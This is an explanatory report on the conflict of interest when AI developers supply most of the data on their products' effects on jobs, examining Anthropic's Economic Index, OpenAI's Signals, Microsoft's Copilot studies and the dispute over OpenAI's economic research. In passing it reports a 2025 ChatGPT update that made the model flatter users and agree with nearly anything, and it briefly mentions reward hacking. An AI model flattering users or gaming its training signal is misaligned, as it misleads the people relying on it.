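# Conflicts of interest when AI developers are the main source of data on their own societal impact

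## What developers can see that outsiders cannot

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), are also the main source of evidence about how those systems affect people's work, health and safety. Their servers handle the conversations, their staff run many of the safety tests, and their economists publish studies of how people use the products. The same companies sell the systems, use them to attract investment, and face regulation if the systems prove harmful. Tobacco firms, drug makers and social media platforms have similarly had the best information about their products' effects while having the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

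### What each side holds

Usage data, or telemetry, are a company's records of what users ask, what the model answers, and when and how often these exchanges happen. The records can be detailed enough to include the calls a model makes to other software and the times a safety filter is triggered, according to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that developers also hold incident reports, internal test results and the data they use to adjust a model's behaviour.

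Developers can also study their own employees. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI tool to which users hand whole tasks rather than single questions, and included OpenAI's staff as one of three groups of users. To test the software that sorted users into developers and other workers, they compared its labels for a small sample of employees with the job titles in OpenAI's personnel files, two sources that outsiders don't have. The software put more than 90% of engineers in the right group.

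A developer can hold data without examining it. In spring 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with nearly anything they told it. In its review of the episode, which the AI Disclosures Project quotes, OpenAI conceded that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

Little of this material reaches the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The average score was about 40, and usage and impact after release were among the least disclosed topics. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the team had since rewritten many of the questions and added new companies, so some of the fall may be due to harder questions and the change in companies.

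Outsiders rely on substitutes for developers' data, and each is incomplete. Surveys can reach workers regardless of which AI product they use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed a national sample of American workers ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they did and which they had used AI for. The answers depend on memory and leave out what the model produced. Official business surveys are less detailed, typically recording whether a firm has adopted AI but not how much it uses or what kind (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025, *Making AI Count*). Payroll records show hiring and departures but not the reasons for them. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card transactions from 174 million consumers and estimated that 2.9% of Americans were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, but card data don't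 show what subscribers did with the service, and they omit people on free plans.

Public collections of real conversations are the closest outsiders have to developers' usage data. WildChat covers general use, while SWE-chat contains coding sessions from open-source programmers. Anthropic (2026) itself describes usage data as "concentrated in a handful of labs" and warns that public datasets lean towards casual use. Logs that users volunteer have a related weakness, since people who share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

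In a review for the Federal Reserve, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effects on the American labour market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. That may be accurate, or it may partly reflect imprecise measures. Outside research is also not fully independent of developers. Bick and colleagues note that several labour-market studies use task counts from developers' chat logs to decide which occupations are exposed to AI, so an error in those counts carries over into work that looks independent.

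### Conflict of interest, fraud and error

A conflict of interest exists when whoever produces or judges evidence stands to gain or lose by what it shows. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives a fuller definition, from medicine. It distinguishes a primary interest, such as sound research, from a secondary one, such as money or reputation. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgments about the primary one. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, and the conflict exists whether or not it sways anybody. The term describes a person's situation, not their character, so noting that OpenAI's economists work for OpenAI doesn't accuse them of anything.

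Researchers with a conflict of interest often ask readers to judge their results without considering who employs them. The National Academies respond that many readers cannot judge the results, that those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and that many research decisions could reasonably go either way. This response is even stronger for usage data, because even expert readers cannot see the conversations the results are based on.

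Fraud is different because it involves knowingly reporting something false. Honest error is different again, and can occur even when no one has a stake in the result. Strauss and his co-authors, who are critics of the AI companies, thanked a reader at Oregon State University for finding a mistake in the first version of their paper.

Most of the problems that conflicts of interest cause don't involve false statements. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that withhold unfavorable internal findings, publish favorable ones, and choose study designs likely to produce them. One example is a Twitter (now X) study of fact-checking notes that users attach to misleading posts. The study measured how far engagement with a post fell after the note appeared, and found a meaningful drop. But most of the sharing had happened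 before then, so measuring total sharing would have shown a much smaller effect for the same posts.

### Seven control points

Anyone who turns usage data into a published finding makes seven decisions, or control points: whom to sample, what to ask, how to classify the answers, which measure to report, who does the analysis, what to publish, and who can check it. Suppose a labour minister asks what share of AI use replaces a worker's task. Anyone who publishes an answer based on usage data has to make all seven decisions.

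The choice of which customers to count can change the answer by itself. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into augmentation, in which the user guides and reviews the work, and automation, in which the user hands it over. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports 52% augmentation and 45% automation for November 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, automation was more common than augmentation. The minister could therefore be told that automation makes up "a little under half" of use or "most of it".

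The findings also depend on which question is asked. A conversation can show whether a user handed over a task, but finding out whether AI replaced a worker's task requires knowing what would have happened without it. Someone who has Claude translate a letter from a landlord has probably not put a translator out of work. Anthropic reports that a Stanford group working with its data from April and May 2026 asked who set the direction of conversations, and found that people did in nearly three-quarters of them. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) ran among its users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Neither result shows whether AI has replaced workers' tasks.

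Bick and colleagues found the clearest distortion in how conversations are classified. They compared their survey with task counts from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 (1 would mean perfect agreement). This seems to be largely because the software that classifies chats usually does not have the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official description includes that task. A lawyer polishing a contract is counted as doing an editor's job, which could lead a naive reader to conclude that AI is replacing editors.

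The choice of measure matters as much. In the data of Johnston and colleagues, fewer than 1% of individual users active on either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates, because the few who used it used it heavily. Here are their figures for the three groups, in June 2026:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
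|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

All of these measure how far people have moved from chatting with AI to delegating work to it. Johnston and colleagues say plainly that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organisation. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) still put the 99.8% figure first in its list of findings.

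It can be hard to tell from outside who does the analysis. Axios credited that study to OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the paper's acknowledgements, which also thank company reviewers, the Columbia and Pennsylvania professors took part as paid contractors for OpenAI. OpenAI's transcript of a company event shows that one author likened the team to "participant observers", anthropologists' term for researchers who live among the people they study. The comparison is fair, because participant observers learn things a visitor would not, but usually also form friendships with the people they study.

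Outsiders depend on what each company chooses to release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) offers researchers data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, but only for consumer use of ChatGPT. If business use is more automated than consumer use, as it is at Anthropic, the release covers the less informative of the two. Google does not publish task-level data, so Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison.

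Finally, outsiders are limited in how they can check a company's findings. Companies mostly release aggregated data, meaning counts or summaries across many users that show no individual conversations. An outsider can compare these counts with a survey, and can sometimes run a published classification prompt on other conversations. But outsiders cannot reclassify the original conversations, which they would need to do to find out whether "automation" was the right label.

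### Incentives that pull both ways

Developers have reasons to make their products look harmless, though they may not always do so. Detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues call keeping them closed an economically rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. On jobs, a developer can comfortably present legislators with a finding that AI mostly assists people. Anthropic found that in conversations about better-paid kinds of work, both Claude and the user contributed more. It wrote that this pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing", but that reading depends heavily on its stated condition that people stay involved in the most valuable tasks.

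But a company that sells labour-saving software also gains from looking disruptive. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times more output tokens in June 2026 than in November 2025. Tokens measure the volume of text, so this does not necessarily mean 13 times the work. The figure is still an advertisement to law firms' managing partners and to investors, though a paralegal would see it as a warning. The Next Web noted that the company selling Codex was also the one measuring its success.

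Bias in AI developers' data is harder to correct for than bias in medical research in one respect. In drug trials, sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them, has a known direction. Company-funded trials tend to report higher effectiveness, so readers can discount their results accordingly. For AI and jobs, there is no obvious direction in which to adjust, since the same number can please investors and alarm regulators, and a company may care more about one audience this year and the other the next. Some findings neither reassure nor do much to sell the product. For example, Anthropic says that people at 58 companies using Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

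### What companies and universities study

If incentives shape research, they should affect which topics researchers choose. Strauss and colleagues looked for this effect in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each, which left the equivalent of 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers on generative AI as a whole.

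They then searched titles and abstracts for words tied to eight areas of risk in real use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 corporate papers, or 4%, matched. Nine were about medicine and eight about misinformation, compared with 53 academic papers on each. Six dealt with effects on users' behaviour, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. They conclude that companies neglect what happens after a system reaches real users.

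The 4% is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, although the AI Disclosures Project's summary describes the remainder as 96% of corporate "safety" output. The search also selected papers by keyword rather than by whether they studied AI after release, so it would count a laboratory study of "reward hacking", in which a model learns to game its training signal, but miss a study of real conversations that used none of the keywords. A footnote in the paper gives another estimate, based on asking two AI models to sort the papers on testing. About 15% to 35% of those papers dealt substantively with use after release, with little difference between companies and universities.

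The academic figure on the main measure was only 6%. Professors have no product to protect, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Lack of data is a plausible explanation for the universities, and Strauss and colleagues rely on it, but their count cannot distinguish its effect from that of research fashion or the ease of running a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The sample also stops in March 2025, before most of the developers' large usage studies came out. The count still shows that, up to that date, neither developers nor academics had published much on several of the harms that were already producing lawsuits.

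### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably argue that publishing some data is better than publishing none, because only they hold it and the public would learn very little if they stayed silent. Anthropic argues that workers, employers and policymakers need reliable data now because AI is developing quickly. Chatbot conversations can include medical worries, legal trouble and trade secrets, so no responsible company would hand them to strangers. Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers so that even OpenAI's own researchers did not read the messages.

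Privacy is a strong reason to withhold raw conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold the other information a company controls. A company can protect privacy and still state which customers it left out, how the answer changes under another measure, and how many analyses it ran and shelved. The argument that some data is better than none also depends on whether readers can tell how the company chose what to release. If they can't, a partial record can mislead them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this point about studies of a product's real benefits, which may each be true but together give a false picture.

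Still, one very good piece of evidence supports the defence. Bick and colleagues could show that chat logs misclassify work only because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had released enough data to compare. Google kept its task data private and drew no criticism from that comparison.

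## Usage reports as evidence about jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that Anthropic started in early 2025, is the best documented of the task counts that Bick and colleagues compared with their survey. It counts conversations with Anthropic's own product, though people mostly cite it as evidence about jobs. Anthropic's own model also does nearly all the classification that links those conversations to occupations.

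### From a conversation to a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the first edition of the index. The team sampled one million Claude conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024, all from people on the Free and Pro plans. They left out business customers, meaning firms on Team and Enterprise plans and anyone using the API (application programming interface), which lets a company connect Claude to its own software. They then analysed the conversations with Clio, a tool presented in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Clio has Claude summarise each conversation or answer a set question about it, groups the answers, and gives staff only the totals for groups above a minimum size.

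First, a small Claude model answers yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" A request for a meal plan would probably pass, because dietitians plan meals. The word "possibly" makes the filter broad, and when the team checked the conversations that passed, 23% were not about work.

Next, Claude matches the conversation to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many for Claude to process at once, so the team had Claude sort them into a tree with 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones, and the tasks at the bottom. Claude picks a broad heading, then a narrower one, then a single task. The software adds up the conversations for each task and discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts, partly for privacy. It credits the rest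 to occupations, dividing a task's conversations equally if several occupations share it. It therefore counts the meal plan as a tiny amount of dietitians' work, though no dietitian took part. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that many such questions probably come from people who want personal advice.

By this method, 37.2% of conversations fell under computing and mathematical occupations, which employ about 4% of American workers. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and that figure had reached 49% by February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These shares are limited as evidence about the labour market. In the first edition, a task needed only 15 conversations in a million to count as one with AI use, and the 49% is cumulative over all editions, so it can hardly fall.

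Anthropic's staff checked 150 of the task labels by hand and found Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the broadest level and 86% at the level of individual tasks. For privacy reasons, they could read only conversations on which users had sent feedback, and these may not be typical. They also judged labels Claude had already supplied, which is an easier test than choosing labels independently and comparing them with Claude's.

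In another, stricter check, the team matched groups of similar conversations to O\*NET, instead of single conversations, and compared the results of the two methods. The results agreed closely for broad occupational categories (a correlation of at least 0.95), less well for occupations (0.70) and poorly for individual tasks (0.47). The finding that computing dominates Claude use is therefore solid, but claims about how much people use Claude for any one task are unreliable.

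### Automation and augmentation

The index's best-known figure, the split between automation and augmentation, comes from a separate classification in which Claude assigns each conversation to one of five patterns. Two count as automation: "directive" use, in which the user hands over a whole task with little further exchange, and the "feedback loop", in which the user mainly passes back results such as error messages. The other three count as augmentation: refining a piece of work together ("task iteration"), asking for an explanation ("learning") and having Claude check the user's own work ("validation"). Handa and colleagues reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation.

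Very similar conversations can be classified differently, one as augmentation and the other as automation. The 2025 paper gives the example of a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants concrete metrics added. It classifies this as task iteration, a form of augmentation. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives the example of a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual, but classifies this as a feedback loop, a form of automation. Under the 2025 instructions, both would probably count as task iteration.

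Labour economists use "automation" and "augmentation" to describe what a technology does to the demand for workers, whereas the index uses them to describe how a user and Claude interact in a conversation. If a café owner spends twenty messages improving a brochure with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if she used to pay a designer to make it. If an accountant has Claude reformat a table and then goes back to her clients, the conversation counts as automation, though nobody has lost any work. Handa and colleagues point out that users may go on editing Claude's answer outside the chat, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than 57%. That is fair, but there is reason to doubt that augmentation in this sense is good news for employment, because it can include work that someone like the café owner's designer was once paid to do.

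The split has also changed over time. Anthropic (2026) gives 56% augmentation and 41% automation for the first edition, probably because it includes in the total the few conversations that fit no pattern. By August 2025 automation had overtaken augmentation, 49% to 47%, which Anthropic took as a sign that users were increasingly delegating whole tasks. By November augmentation was ahead again, and Anthropic concluded that the August figures had overstated the speed of the trend. PPC Land reports that augmentation was 53% in February 2026, one point higher than in November.

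Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged more collaboration in the autumn of 2025. It also discloses in a footnote that it changed the classifier between the two editions, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Different models can sort the same conversations differently. Anthropic describes these effects as modest, but the shift toward collaboration was only four or five percentage points, so even a modest effect could account for part of it. Running both models on the same conversations and publishing both results would show how much of the change came from users.

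### Whose conversations count

Anthropic's first usage report left out business customers, which made its findings look more reassuring about jobs than a fuller count would have. When Anthropic first published figures for business use through its API, in September 2025, 77% of that use was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that made its earlier findings less reassuring.

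The API figure also has a weakness, because the pipeline processes each prompt and answer separately, with nothing to link them. An hour of back-and-forth through a company's own software may therefore look like dozens of separate instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds to the problem by splitting a job into many small calls, which the pipeline labels as distinct tasks. In February 2026, when Claude Code had grown to a large share of API traffic, the API automation share dropped sharply. PPC Land attributes the drop to how the workflows are classified, and it is hard to believe that businesses had suddenly switched to collaborative use.

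Another choice is whether to count conversations or people. Imagine a service with 1,000 conversations in a week, of which 10 programmers hold 400 and 300 other users hold 600. Programmers account for 40% of use but only about 3% of users. Suppose that programmers automate 75% of their conversations, meaning they hand over the whole task, and everyone else automates 30%. That makes 300 plus 180 automated conversations, or 48% of the total, but the average user automates only about 31% of their conversations. A report could therefore correctly state either that nearly half of AI use is automation or that the typical person automates less than a third of their conversations.

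Handa and colleagues checked for this problem by counting accounts instead of conversations, and the ranking of occupational categories hardly changed. That is good evidence for the ranking in December 2024, before coding agents took up much of Claude's traffic. They did not recount the automation split this way, so the problem may still affect it.

Even a count of users would not show what jobs they hold. Anthropic linked a survey of users to their Claude sessions and found that managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. For example, when a manager uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, the session is counted under another occupation.

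The results also depend on when the sample is taken. Until 2026, each edition used snapshots of about a week, and the first covered the run-up to Christmas. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Personal use also varies within a week, from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic replaced the snapshots with continuous sampling in its June 2026 report, which removes most of this problem.

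### How OpenAI and Microsoft count

OpenAI and Microsoft use similar logs but measure different things. OpenAI (2026) set up Signals, a public data series updated quarterly, to report how people use consumer ChatGPT. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. Google's AI & Economy ATLAS is a similar project for Gemini, and Tomlinson and colleagues list it among the studies closest to theirs.

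| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Tomlinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Claude.ai consumers; API customers separately | ChatGPT consumers aged 18 and over | US consumers, January to September 2024 |
| Unit | Conversation | Message | Work activity within a conversation |
| Classifier | Claude | Automated, model not named | GPT-4o |
| Main categories | Automation, augmentation | Asking, doing, expressing | User's goal, AI's action |

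OpenAI sorts messages into three categories that don't correspond to Anthropic's two. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having ChatGPT perform a task, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. Anthropic counts the marketing strategy that a user refines over several turns as augmentation, while OpenAI counts most of its messages as "doing". Because OpenAI counts messages, a long exchange also weighs more than a short one. OpenAI suggests that policymakers could use Signals to see whether AI is augmenting workers or replacing them, but they can't tell from these categories, because "doing" includes both the café owner's brochure and the accountant's table.

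Signals also leaves out anyone who has refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. These may include people who handle confidential material, such as lawyers and doctors, in which case the data would understate professional use. OpenAI says that the consumer-only design probably underrepresents use at large organisations. It sensibly adds random noise to the published statistics to prevent individuals from being identified, but this makes small differences between groups harder to trust.

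Two studies outside OpenAI give some idea of how well such sorting works. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes the instructions given to its classifier, which use "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Many real messages are less clear. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared a classifier's labels with human ones for 194 conversations. The most common mistake, made 15 times, was labeling personal conversations as work. Such errors would make AI look more important at work than it is. The labels "asking" and "doing" were fairly reliable, but when the classifier chose "expressing", people agreed only 35% of the time.

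Microsoft's method is the most thorough of the three but also the least tidy. Tomlinson and colleagues took about 100,000 ordinary conversations, plus another 100,000 in which users had given a thumbs up or down. For each conversation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short description of what the user wanted and another of what the AI did, then matched each description to the relevant activities among 332 work activities from O\*NET. The two lists of activities often differed, and in 40% of conversations they had nothing in common. For example, if a user wants to repair a printer, the AI's activity is explaining or advising. Keeping the lists separate helps distinguish work that AI assists from work it performs.

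The team combined these labels into an "applicability score" for each occupation. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of Copilot use add nothing to the score. Every other activity adds its importance to the job, multiplied by the share of conversations in which Copilot completed it and by the share in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of it. For example, an activity that makes up 20% of a job's weight, with shares of 80% and 50%, adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The absolute scores depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold, as the team acknowledges, but the ranking of occupations barely does. Computing, sales and administrative support jobs scored high, and higher-paid occupations scored only slightly above others (a correlation of 0.13 with wages).

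Microsoft also tested its classifier in a more demanding way than Anthropic did. People labelled 195 conversations, and the team measured agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. These figures don't show that Microsoft's labels are worse than Anthropic's, despite Anthropic's figure of 86%. They suggest that people often disagree about which work activity a conversation belongs to, which Anthropic's check would not have revealed.

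Microsoft's newer study shows how much usage figures depend on the product studied. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5.5 million sessions of M365 Copilot Chat, the version Microsoft sells to companies. It estimated that 82% to 89% of use was for work, and compared this with the 27% that OpenAI's 2025 usage study found for ChatGPT. Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information or for improvements to existing content. Almost half of the work activities that consultants perform did not appear in the logs. This could mean that AI cannot do much of consulting, but Counts and colleagues, who work for the company selling the product, describe such gaps as the next frontier for adoption.

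### From use to employment

Anthropic's logs record the tasks that people bring to Claude. They can show early that a kind of task is moving into automated systems, as customer-service work has, but they don't record how many people an employer has, or would have had without AI. One insurance company might lay off ten claims clerks and have Claude process the claims through the API. Another might be growing, hire ten more clerks, and use Claude for the overflow. The logs could look identical for both. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about employment have to join usage data to other records.

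In March 2026 Anthropic published a score called "observed exposure", which estimates how much of an occupation's work Claude users are already doing with AI. A task counts only if an earlier study judged that a language model could speed it up and if people use Claude for it enough in their work. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. Occupations employing 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

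Giving augmentation half weight is reasonable, but it is a guess. If Claude could help with tasks that fill 80% of an occupation's time and all of that help were augmentation, the occupation would score 40%. With a weight of three quarters, it would score 60%. Ambiguities in the definition of augmentation therefore directly affect which jobs look threatened.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used the score to study wages in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They took 321 occupations with official pay and employment figures from 2015 to 2025 and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored 0.5 or more. They compared how pay changed after 2023 in the exposed occupations with how it changed in the rest, a design called difference-in-differences. This design removes the effects of lasting differences between occupations and of shocks that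 hit all of them in the same year. It can't remove the effects of anything else that happened to exposed occupations in particular after 2023.

Edlich and Slok found that real wages in exposed occupations were about 6.7% lower than the comparison would predict, but they found no statistically significant effect on employment. The 6.7% is a one-off gap, because the equation measures the level of pay, although the report describes it as slower wage growth. Edlich and Slok interpret the two results together as a sign that firms are holding down pay instead of cutting staff. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a combined $28 billion a year.

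The wage estimate is fairly precise, but the employment estimate is too uncertain to support this reading. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so large job losses remain possible. Some of the report's own breakdowns show significant falls in employment, of roughly 40% in the second-lowest quarter of occupations by pay and 27% in service jobs. Falls that large probably reflect the small number of exposed occupations in each group more than any effect of AI. The same doubt applies to the report's most striking result, a 24.3% wage loss in service occupations, and Edlich and Slok do advise caution about that one.

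Edlich and Slok also acknowledge that their sample covers fewer than half of all occupations and that the recovery from the pandemic may have affected the results. They argue that their figures are conservative because Claude is only one AI product and its logs understate total use. But Bick and colleagues found that chat logs assign work to the wrong occupations. Such errors can put an occupation on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold, which could raise or lower the estimate. The report also describes Anthropic as the only AI provider to have released usage data for research, although its own tables include Microsoft's Copilot scores. Edlich and Slok could have repeated the main test with those scores to see whether the result held for another company's users.

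### Payrolls, surveys and employers' own records

The most useful evidence about employment itself comes from sources that count workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, used records from the payroll company ADP in a 2025 paper. By Anthropic's account, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mostly because employers hired less rather than dismissed more people. In August 2026 the same economists put employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The newer paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which suggests that they did not find large job losses across the workforce despite the gap for young workers.

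The payroll figures are independent of any AI company, but Anthropic says the 2025 paper also used the index's split between automation and augmentation.

Anthropic's own study of employment combined observed exposure with the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, enough to rule out a rise on the scale of the 2008 recession among white-collar workers, but not a milder one. The study also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. TechInformed reports that Anthropic soon had to correct the chart for this finding because the labels for the most and least exposed groups were swapped.

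Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence available around June 2026 and came to a similar view. They judged the overall effects small and mixed, with some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change still to come, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They also think the recent rise in American productivity mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. They have no AI product to sell, though their paper gives the views of staff and not of the Federal Reserve.

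Payrolls, household surveys and the Fed's review all point towards weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, with little sign so far of mass layoffs. Almost none of this pattern would show up in chat logs, because a graduate who never gets an interview leaves no trace in an employer's use of Claude. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, and some of its most informative recent work on jobs relies on other sources. Its economists conducted 66 interviews for *Working with AI* (2026), which reported the reduced hiring at client companies. Those companies had all chosen to use Claude, so they can't represent employers in general.

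Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of AI agents grew, and by August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. A fast-growing AI company is a very untypical employer, and a company that sells agents benefits from a report that its own staff get more done with them. But the study could follow the same people's work before and after they took up AI, because Anthropic held both the usage logs and the personnel records. To repeat the study elsewhere, an outside economist would need both an employer and an AI developer to share their records.

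## The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Outsiders can find the flaws in a usage report only if the company publishes it. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two people had left its economic research team partly out of frustration over this. OpenAI disputed the account. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because only OpenAI knows which studies its economists began but never released.

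### Cunningham's departure and Kwon's reply

OpenAI's economists once belonged to a team called AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. It also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

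Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting. That month the team released a large study of how people use ChatGPT, written with the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI emphasised in its announcement that people's use of ChatGPT was creating economic value, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says 70% of ChatGPT Use is Non-Work Related* reports.

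In an internal memo responding to Cunningham's departure, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

WIRED made this public under the headline "OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy". In its summary, which CleanTechnica (2025) reproduced, WIRED attributed the claim about publishing to four people close to the situation. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded its economic research.

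### Documents and anonymous sources

The two internal messages are the best evidence. WIRED learned of Cunningham's message from sources, but OpenAI presumably has a copy and could have exposed a misquotation. The message shows that an economist on the team thought advocacy was getting in the way of research, but not that OpenAI blocked a paper. Neither message, as quoted, names a blocked paper. Other outlets made stronger claims than the quotations support. Landymore, for example, changed "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm".

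The quoted words from Kwon's memo can be read in two ways. He may have meant that a company should help fix the problems it causes, which is reasonable, and telling researchers so isn't censorship. Or he may have meant that economists can publish on a harm only once OpenAI has a remedy to offer, in which case harms without a remedy will go unreported.

The central claim, that OpenAI became more "guarded" about unwelcome findings, rests on the four anonymous sources, as does the link between this and the second departure. Employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs, so anonymity is no reason to dismiss them. Still, readers can't tell whether the four saw decisions being made or heard about them from each other. Researchers may also blame politics when a company turns down their papers for poor quality.

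OpenAI's reply doesn't answer the allegation either. A research team can grow, take on more topics and publish more papers while holding back the ones that would embarrass its employer.

A list of every study the team has begun since October 2024, including abandoned ones, would help greatly to settle the dispute. It would need to give each study's question and result, the date the economists thought it was ready, the changes reviewers asked for, and the date of release or the reason for shelving it. If unwelcome results came out about as often and as quickly as welcome ones, WIRED's sources would look mistaken. Someone outside the company would have to read the shelved drafts, since reviewers can reject a weak paper and an inconvenient one in the same polite terms. Medical researchers have used such lists to measure publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more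 likely to be published than others.

Even a complete list would omit studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. An investigator would have to interview current and former staff to learn about those.

### How true papers can add up to a misleading record

Even if WIRED's sources are right, everything OpenAI published could still be accurate. An in-house team can slant the picture with accurate papers, most simply through its choice of questions. A study of how much time ChatGPT saves an accountant will produce different evidence from a study of whether accounting firms still hire trainees. Both are reasonable projects, but a manager who funds only the first kind will have no results from the second to suppress.

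Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a team finishes one welcome study and one unwelcome study every month. The company releases the welcome studies after two months and the unwelcome ones after eight, because lawyers and communications staff have more questions about them. After a year the public has seen ten welcome studies and four unwelcome ones, although the company has suppressed nothing and could defend each delay. Delay does more damage in AI than in slower fields, because a study of last year's models may no longer interest anyone when it comes out.

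A paper's framing affects what readers take from it. The same result can support the title "AI broadens workers' roles" or "Workers send fewer jobs to specialists", and reporters on tight deadlines will often follow the title.

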